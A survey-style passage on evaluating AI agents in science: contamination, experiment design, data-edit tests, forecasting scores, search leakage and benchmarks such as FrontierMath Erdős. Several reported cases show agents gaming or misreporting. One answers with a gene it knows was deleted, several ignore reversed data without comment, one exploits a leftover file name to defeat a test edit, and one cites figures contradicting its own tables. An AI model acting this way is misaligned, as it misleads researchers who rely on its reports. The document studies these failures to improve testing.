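Early tests of this kind used real laws. King describes BACON, a program from the 1980s that searched numerical data for constant ratios and products and could rediscover the form of well-known scientific laws. BACON used only the numbers, but a language model is trained on text that includes these laws, so when it "discovers" Newton's law of gravity it may be repeating a textbook. This is a case of *contamination*, which means that the answer, or strong hints of it, appears in a system's training data or in anything it can look up.

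Many designers now change the laws of physics in their test problems, so that an agent that recites the textbook gets the wrong answer. A designer might, for example, make a force weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Gravity-Bench-v1*, gave agents a limited budget for observing a simulated gravitational system, and in some cases made gravity behave differently from real gravity. NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with a modified version of a standard law.

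Testers also have to decide what counts as finding the law. Comparing the agent's predictions with what the simulated world does under new conditions is easy to automate, but a flexible formula can predict well and still have the wrong form. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore scores the structure of the law an agent proposes, not how well it fits. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores both the predictions and the agent's explanation. *EurekaBench* (2026) has 26 long tasks in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics, and a list of 306 insights that a correct mechanism should support. The strongest agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but did much worse on the insights.

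### How much an experiment can teach

Many of these tests let the agent choose its own experiments, so testers need a measure of how good a choice was. The usual one is *expected information gain*, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, averaged over the results it might give. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

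*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

expected information gain = *H* before the experiment − average *H* after it.

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of entropy is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, have an entropy of 1 bit, so no experiment can provide more than 1 bit of information about which is true.

Suppose that in one experiment both hypotheses predict a positive result with probability 0.9. Whatever happens, A and B remain equally likely, so the experiment yields 0 bits. In another experiment, A predicts a positive result with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Half of all results will then be positive, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After a positive result, the probability of A is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and the remaining entropy is

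−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

A negative result leaves the same amount of uncertainty, but with B more likely. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. Repeating the experiment brings the total to about 0.74 bits. The second run adds less than the first because 18% of the time the two results will conflict, leaving A and B equally likely again.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that the gain also equals the uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter knew which hypothesis was true. In the example this is again 1 − 0.47. This form helps to explain why the experiment with the least predictable result may be a poor choice. If the result is a coin toss under both hypotheses, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

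*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that choosing the experiment that scores best on this measure each time may not produce the best series, because an experiment that teaches little now can make later ones more informative. Calibrating an instrument is one example. The calculation also covers only the listed hypotheses. If neither A nor B is true, an experiment can score 0.53 bits and still leave the researcher confident in a false conclusion.

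### What agents do when they choose the experiments

In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) used expected information gain to score agents' experiments in ten simulated environments. All the approaches they tried in early 2025 struggled both to design experiments and to work out a model from the results.

The best recent models choose experiments considerably better than simple automatic methods, at least in one simulated branch of chemistry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) built 200 artificial reactions, each of which follows one of 20 known mechanisms for how a catalyst turns a starting material into a product. In each of five rounds, the agent picks the starting concentrations and receives six noisy measurements over time. A fitting program then calculates how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits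 best at the end, so the score depends on which experiments it chose, not on what it concluded from them.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten models. It beat both a fixed design that spread the five experiments evenly over the possible concentrations and a standard optimisation method that learned from each round. A program that estimated expected information gain did better still. Before each round, it fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data, simulated many possible experiments under each mechanism, and chose the experiment that should best distinguish the mechanisms. The comparison is uneven because the language models had no simulator, but it suggests that an agent should probably use such a program where one exists instead of relying on its own judgement.

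Kuroki and colleagues also had AI judges score the agents' written reasoning. Weaker models could often identify the plausible mechanisms and describe how they differed. They were worse at choosing an experiment to distinguish the mechanisms and at predicting what each would produce. Two researchers with chemistry training rated 60 of the same records. Their ratings supported the judges' scores for prediction, but supported the scores for experiment design less consistently.

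*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose their own experiments with agents that received preset measurements. It used 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, a period chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Each relation came in its original form and in an altered one. The strict standard required an agent to predict new results accurately and write down the exact formula.

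With four preset measurements, nine models succeeded on average in 58.6% of runs with the original classical laws and never succeeded with the altered ones. On the recent relations, the averages were 21.3% for the originals and 8.9% for the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones, but a shortage of data may explain much of the gap. When the law is unaltered, a model can recall the formula and needs the four measurements only to confirm it. If the law has been altered, a model that correctly rejects the textbook version still has to find the right replacement, and many formulas can pass through four points. The models did slightly better on altered relations when the original was recent and unfamiliar, which fits the researchers' explanation, though the two collections may also differ in difficulty.

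The strongest model did better when it chose its own experiments, but some weaker models did worse. On the altered recent relations, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from 72 runs, so Astra gained five successes and Terra lost five. Terra fell further on the unaltered recent relations, from 20.8% to 6.9%. Agents that chose their own experiments also chose when to stop, so stopping too soon may explain some of the weaker results.

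### Whether the answer follows the data

An agent can correctly answer a question about a dataset without using the dataset. In one case from *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1, the correct answer, was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

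Zhang and Li argue that nobody can reliably tell from one run whether an agent's answer depends on the data, even by reading every step. Two agents could take the same steps on the original data, yet only one would change its answer if the data changed. The tester therefore has to change the data. Zhang and Li gave each agent several versions of the same single-cell datasets, which record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. For every question, they fixed in advance a statistic that determines the answer the data support, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. They recalculated this statistic after each edit to confirm that the edit had worked.

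| Edit | Example | What the answer should do | What agents running Claude models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the support unchanged | Shuffle the cells and rename the donors | Stay the same | Gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as in plain reruns |
| Withdraw the support | Delete the gene in question | Change, or come with a warning that the data cannot decide | Gave the warning in 35% of runs, and still scored 77% on the benchmark |
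| Reverse the support | Move a gene's activity to another cell type | Switch to the newly supported answer | Switched in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30% |

The edits have to be thorough. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

On the original data, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time, but they were right 83% of the time when given only the question and some background. Zhang and Li then measured "evidence-grounded accuracy", which counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the supporting evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The agents scored 41% on this measure. The models' ranking also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy, 87%, and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly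 but scored 31% on the stricter measure. With only six agents, this reversal could be chance, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without warning that evidence was missing.

Some of this behaviour is defensible. The questions were multiple choice and had no "cannot tell" option, so an agent without evidence had reason to give its best guess. When Zhang and Li added such an option, credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data did not change. A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts established biology. But a careful biologist would report the conflict, and most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one.

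The agents seem to have ignored reversed data mainly because they relied on prior knowledge. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but tended not to rely on it when they recognised the genes. On four problems with synthetic genetic data, where they had little relevant knowledge to recall, their answers changed with the data about as often as repeated runs agreed with each other. However, accuracy on these problems was only 42% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0% for Haiku.

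Zhang and Li used the same edits to test the graders. A good grader should rate a run that follows reversed data above one that ignores it, but the benchmark's own scoring did so only 11% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This was almost inevitable, since the scoring compares every answer with the original key. AI judges did no better, at 10% and 12%, which is more worrying because they could see a condensed record of the analysis. They also had the original key, and nobody had told them about the edits. When Zhang and Li asked the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70%.

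These results cover a small part of one benchmark. Only 22 of its 193 questions had an answer that a single statistic could settle. Zhang and Li dropped four of the 22 because the original data did not support the official answer, so a tester's "known" answer can also be wrong.

### Right answer, wrong mechanism

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. To tell a predictor from a cause, a tester has to intervene, or look at conditions where the usual association no longer holds. Some philosophers define explanation roughly as information about what would happen if things were different. Boge and Mosig (2025) similarly argue that explanations of how an AI system reached its output can help scientists understand something only if the scientists can test them.

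For the purposes of a test, a good explanation correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the causes it names. It also holds in conditions other than those that suggested it, or states where it stops holding. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the explanation sounds right or whether people can follow it, which was the difficulty with the certified Riemann proof. Zhao and colleagues found that agents could write good explanations of a law and still submit a formula that gave wrong numbers. Gandhi and colleagues used a more practical test, passing one agent's explanation to another and checking whether the second agent's predictions improved.

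Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested mechanisms with a simulated light detector embedded in ice. Electrons and muons, their heavier relatives, both produce flashes of light in the ice. The AI agent had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish the two particles. One good method is to measure the share of the light that arrives within a billionth of a second of the first photon. This works because a muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp early burst, while an electron sets off a shower of particles whose light is more spread out in time.

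Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each. He counted the runs in which the agent's method worked on the data it presented, but its explanation contradicted those data or generalized far beyond them.

| What the prompt contained | Claude runs with a wrong mechanism | Gemini runs with a wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
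| Only the research question and practical details | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure, including a step for challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The good method and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two hints, one partly true and one false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude runs in the first row made the same mistake. Each agent calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's total duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst. But the electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few of these arrived very late. The late photons stretched the event's duration, so most of the others fell into its first quarter. When Eulig used a fixed window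 of one billionth of a second on the same data, the order reversed, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons per event, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both.

Another Claude run shows that an agent can respond honestly to evidence at one step and not at the next. All five agents that were given the false hint that electrons have the larger share of early light tested and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it with numbers that conflicted with its own tables. It claimed a spread of 10–15 billionths of a second for muons, but the spread in its data was 6.7 billionths at 10 metres.

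The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look, because an agent that proposes no mechanism cannot propose a wrong one. Four of the five Claude runs with the five-step procedure proposed none and settled on counting photons or on a statistical combination of measurements. None of the five agents given the open question found a timing measure that worked at every distance, although all five that were given the good method applied it correctly.

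Eulig proposes a check that takes little work. A reviewer uses the agent's stated mechanism to predict whether a measurement should rise or fall under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then checks what happens under those conditions. This would have flagged four of the seven wrong mechanisms using data already in the agents' own results. Finding the other three required a comparison with the known good method, which nobody has for an open problem. A mechanism that passes may still be wrong, since another condition could refute it.

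Eulig designed the check after classifying the runs, so nobody knows how many wrong mechanisms it would catch in new work. He classified all 28 runs himself, and they come from a single simulation. The study shows that capable agents sometimes make this error, but the samples are far too small to estimate how often.

### From test questions to research projects

Each of these tests isolates one skill, but a research project needs many at once. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well performance on isolated skills predicts performance on projects. Its benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, has 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, grouped into 43 research scenarios such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. It also includes eight projects in which a model proposes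 candidates, receives results from a simulation or other calculation, and tries again.

The best average scores on the questions were 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics (both GPT-5). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions that are not tied to research projects. Scores also differed greatly between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule but 0.23 on deducing structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it used different questions, so its results can't be used to update these scores.

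Question scores predicted success well in some projects and very poorly in others. Models that did well on questions about manipulating genes and predicting molecular properties also did well in the matching projects. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom, yet three models found the best candidate among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. A model can apparently do this by following the feedback from each round, without knowing much about why one complex is better than another.

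The opposite happened with chemical synthesis. The top models answered questions about single reactions well, but none beat older specialised software at planning a complete route to a molecule, often because they proposed invalid molecules or reactions. One reason may be that errors accumulate over many steps. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 20% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, did best on this project. Eight projects with one search method are too few to estimate precisely how question scores relate to project performance, but they show that a high question score doesn't guarantee success on a project.

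Song and colleagues also found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same problems. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, every pair had a correlation above 0.8 between their scores across scenarios. This could mean that some scenarios are hard for all models. The wrong answers are better evidence of a shared weakness. On 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, all four models gave the same wrong answer to four. Four models picking at random among three wrong options would all choose the same one once in 27 times. Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned from similar data.

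A majority vote among several models is less useful when the models share errors. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it will still be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

### Discoveries that nobody can plant

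A simulated test problem includes only what its designer thought of. In Kuroki and colleagues' simulated reactions, the true mechanism is always one of 20 on a list, and the measurement noise follows a bell curve. A real chemist may have a contaminated sample, a drifting instrument or a mechanism nobody has proposed. Success in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice any of these.

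Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* distinguishes discoveries that solve a well-specified problem from those that reveal something unexpected. Its example of an unexpected discovery is the first known pulsar, which Jocelyn Bell Burnell found in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed regular bursts in the output of a new radio telescope that she could not explain. Known-answer tests suit discoveries of the well-specified kind. A tester can plant an anomaly to see whether an agent notices it, but can only plant anomalies that the tester has already imagined.

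Scoring against a planted answer can penalise a real discovery, because a tester who accepted only the planted method would mark down an agent that found a better one. Eulig points out that his method for separating muons from electrons is not the only one that works, and he avoided the problem by checking each agent's claims against that agent's own data.

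## Predictions scored against results nobody yet has

In a prospective test, an experiment or a later event will supply the answer, so nobody has to plant one. The tester also doesn't need to follow the system's reasoning. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a compound will slow the growth of certain cells, with a 200-page explanation that nobody can follow. A clerk can still score the prediction by comparing it with the laboratory's result.

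How much a forecasting test shows depends on what the testers fix beforehand. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a strict version, in which testers timestamp the model, its prompts, its inputs and its forecasts before they collect the results, then score the forecasts by rules declared in advance. They must also count every forecast, because anyone who makes enough predictions can point to some good ones. The paper states that its own benchmark falls short of this standard. Most of the studies below also fall short, because they use results that already exist and rely on the model not having seen them.

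### CASP, the blind contest in protein structure

CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), which researchers have run every two years since 1994, shows how a prospective test can work for a whole field. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. The organisers ask laboratories that have just determined a protein's shape, or soon will, to withhold it. The organisers release only the amino acid sequence, and entrants submit predicted shapes before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the shapes found by experiment.

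For the main score, software lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 scores 70 out of 100. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92. Biologists could accept this result without knowing how the network produced its answers, and the network could not have memorised the structures because they were not public.

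CASP depends on a steady supply of results that laboratories were going to produce anyway and are willing to withhold for a while, and few other fields have such a supply.

### Scoring a probability

Many predictions are probabilities, and the usual way to score them is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

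(*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Testers average the scores over many forecasts.

This rule rewards honesty. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 0.8 can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would give 0.20, and saying 0.5 would give 0.25. Plain accuracy does not reward honesty in this way, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count as equally good when the event happens.

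A Brier score means little without a comparison. Someone who gives every event a 5% chance, when 5% of the events happen, will average 0.0475 without any skill. Testers therefore compare a system with a simple baseline like this and, preferably, with experts who answered the same questions.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how an average score can mislead when it mixes rare events with even chances. In a set of 100 questions, 50 might be about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the rest gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10. The second forecaster looks better, although in science the rare events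 that only the first could predict may well be the discoveries.

Testers also measure *calibration*, which is good when events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In Paleka and colleagues' example, someone gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners, including the winner, 10% each, and the other 95 get 0.5% each. This forecaster is worse calibrated but has a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

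### How well AI systems predict experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known early comparison of models with experts. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and altered the findings, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", but left the background and methods unchanged. Models and experts then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. The researchers counted whichever version a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 human experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among answers from people who rated their expertise on an item most highly, accuracy was 66.2%. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for both models and experts.

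Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting, because one of them contains the true result. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were evidently using the background and methods too. Still, BrainBench doesn't show that they could have stated the result without seeing it as an option.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 experiments from recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest asked for a number or a description of the outcome. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. Neither group did well, since guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%.

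The experts knew which of their answers to trust. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating the models gave. The models were more accurate on questions the experts had rated as predictable, so a researcher deciding whether to rely on one of these models would have been better guided by a colleague's rating than by the model's own.

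This seems to contradict BrainBench, where the models' confidence was informative. One likely reason is that BrainBench calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities, whereas SciPredict asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5. The tasks also differed. The models in SciPredict date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may not be as bad at judging their own predictions.

Narrower tests have given better results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A system that combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a paper-search agent was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of the human experts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models received the plans that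 economists file before a study and predicted the size of the effects. Their forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect, or the average effect in other papers. The 3,068 effects came from 39 papers, and effects within a paper are unlikely to be independent, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Longer plans led to better forecasts. They contain more information, but they may also reveal what the economists expected to find, in which case the forecasts would partly reflect the economists' own judgement.

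### How the answers leak

Testers who use real results mostly have to prevent contamination by choosing results that came out after the model's training data ended, since they cannot change the laws of physics.

A model's training data can include material from after its published cut-off date. Companies give these dates to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and later stages of training can add newer material. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When a prompt gave the cut-off as November, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. The only firm limit is a model's release date, provided nobody changes the model afterwards. SciPredict used papers published after 31 March 2025, but it tested models such as GPT-5.2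 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out late that year. The low scores suggest that little from those papers leaked into the models' training data.

Findings also circulate in different wording before a paper appears, for example in the Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks that Abram mentions. Searching a model for memorised text will not detect this. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation, namely passages that the model predicts easily but ordinary compression software can't shrink much, and found none. A model trained on a slide that reported the same result would also pass this check. Their stronger evidence is that a small model still beat the experts when they trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items.

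Live search is worse. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for about 390 forecasting questions that had already been settled, using a filter meant to exclude anything published after each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One filtered search about North Korean missile launches before 2024 returned a database from 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023. Another page was an old article with a sidebar linking to a new one. A third was dated 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

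El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. Pages with strong or complete leaks improved the score to 0.11, making a forecaster with almost no skill look like a good one. They had picked questions that had a revealing page, so the effect on a typical benchmark would probably be smaller. Filtering out the revealing pages may not be enough either, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a December 2018 cutoff, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

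Testers can switch search off, as Sehwag and colleagues did, but this tests the system without a tool scientists would normally let it use. El Lahib and colleagues recommend letting the system search a frozen copy of the web instead.

| Study | Main safeguard | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Memorisation checks, and a small model with a controlled training set | Paraphrased findings, in the larger models |
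| Sehwag and colleagues | Papers from after March 2025, with search off | Anything public before a model's release |
| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | Papers from after the cut-off, and a further test on unpublished ideas | Later papers, if the search agent can reach them |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | Results released after the cut-off | Talks or drafts that the search for earlier results missed |

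### Contests and future papers

Another way to get fresh answers is to use fields where experts compete and reveal their work on a known date. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* tried this with Formula 1 and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Models proposed design ideas for the 2026 racing cars, and the researchers compared these ideas with 40 innovations that appeared before the season. The best model, GPT-5.2, matched 10 of the 40, but it proposed 166 ideas. In the card game, models built decks from a newly updated set of cards. The cards they chose most often tended to be those professionals adopted, with a correlation of 0.74.

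Racing teams have strong reasons to keep a good idea secret until they have to show it, which limits contamination. However, the test measures how closely a prediction matches what experts chose. An idea that no team used counts as a miss even if it would have made the car faster, so the test can penalise a real discovery, as tests with planted answers can.

Abram suggests doing something similar with research ideas. As a feasibility test, he used a language model to extract 414 suggestions for future work from 300 quantum science papers, all from late February 2026. A tester could hide these suggestions from a system, ask it what should come next, and look for matches. Authors sometimes leave out their most promising ideas to protect them from competitors, so Abram also proposes checking whether anyone publishes a paper on the system's idea months later. The scoring would have to penalise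 vagueness, since "extend this to higher dimensions" will come true for almost any paper. He has not yet scored any system on the dataset.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Mathematics allows a test on unsolved questions without the long wait, because Lean can check a solution as soon as it arrives. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with no human help, no internet access, and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

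A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs and proved one about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem, but the result did not count because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

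Spending more evidently helped, but only with some problems. Astra solved three more in further attempts outside the official rules, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. It succeeded on every attempt at the two problems it had solved officially, six attempts at one and four at the other, but all 172 attempts at 56 of the others failed.

A test like this measures how often a system working alone can settle a question that an expert picked in advance, and at what price. AI companies' announcements rarely include this information. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not".

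Failures are harder to interpret. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the May proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some conjectures might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. At least 15 of Astra's 66 official failures were therefore on problems that people or AI systems could solve by that date. These solutions may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest.

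A model that solves an unsolved problem cannot have memorised the solution, but it may have combined known techniques in a way nobody had tried, and experts need time to judge how much of the proof is new. The test also does not measure the ability to find good questions, which in much of mathematics is the harder part.

### Slow results and unexplained predictions

Outside mathematics, a prospective test can take longer than the system stays in use. If a drug trial lasts five years, the score will describe a model that its maker replaced long before the trial ended. Testers therefore prefer questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether a compound binds to a protein, to slower ones, such as whether it helps patients live longer. Correct predictions on the quick questions are only indirect evidence that the system can predict the answers to the slow ones.

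Scoring only the predictions that have resolved so far introduces a subtler bias. A trial may stop early because the drug is clearly harming patients, so the trials that finish first may include too many harmful drugs. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If it appears in a 2025 test of settled questions, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for similar reasons. Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the scoring date.

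High accuracy can also come from predicting results that hardly needed testing. If a forecaster can rightly be 95% sure which of two results an experiment will give, the experiment can provide at most about 0.29 bits of information on average. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* raises the question, based on its own forecasting success, of what economists gain from studies that only modestly change what people already expected.

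A good prediction doesn't have to come with an explanation, either. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models trained on scientific text in reverse order still excelled at BrainBench. These models were not following an argument from methods to results as a reader would. King points out that predictive systems do not necessarily form hypotheses about why their predictions hold, and this applies to AlphaFold 2, which predicts structures extremely well. For many purposes the prediction is enough, such as when a biologist needs a protein's shape.

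A system can predict well without having found a cause, just as a barometer can predict a storm without identifying its cause. When people want to know what would happen if they changed something, the tester therefore has to ask the system to predict the results of interventions that somebody will then carry out.

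## Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses

An AI system can write hundreds of hypotheses in a day, but laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, and a laboratory may have the money to test only ten. Someone has to choose those ten, and the public mostly hears about the ones that worked. To judge a reported success, a reader needs to know what the system predicted, who chose the predictions to test, what the researchers compared them with, what they measured, and whether anyone has repeated the experiment.

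### What one confirmed hit is worth

Suppose that 10% of the drugs on a laboratory's shelf would slow the growth of certain cancer cells in a dish. Someone who picks ten drugs at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and with thirty drugs the chance is 96%. In general, if a share *h* of the candidates would succeed and the laboratory tests *n* of them at random, the chance of at least one success is

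1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

An AI system with no insight could easily produce a "confirmed discovery" under these conditions. But if only one drug in 1,000 worked, a single success in ten tests would be impressive, because random picking would produce one only about 1% of the time. Readers can't tell whether a success reflects insight or chance unless the report gives both the number of attempts and the hit rate of ordinary screening.

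Some hits are false positives, and when few of the tested hypotheses are true, these can outnumber the real hits. Researchers usually test the hits a second time, preferably with a different method.

CAS, a chemical information service, reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of the genomes and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of about 5%. A mixture of the designed phages held back bacteria that had evolved to resist the natural phage used as a template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

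### Protein binders and their baseline

Protein design has better baselines than most of biology because many groups have attempted the same task. That task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed binders with almost no human help after a long initial prompt, using protein-design software already common in the field. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

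Of 1,320 protein designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The hit rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1%, depending on the model and on whether it handled one target at a time. Anthropic calculated a typical rate for the field of 10–15% from a public database of designed proteins.

With this many designs, luck can't explain the difference, but the choice of targets might. Claude's hit rates ranged from 0% on some targets to 90% on others. A designer who succeeds 50% of the time on easy targets and 5% on hard ones would score 41% on a set with four fifths easy targets, but 14% on a set with one fifth. The database and Anthropic's campaign contain different mixtures of targets, so their overall rates aren't directly comparable.

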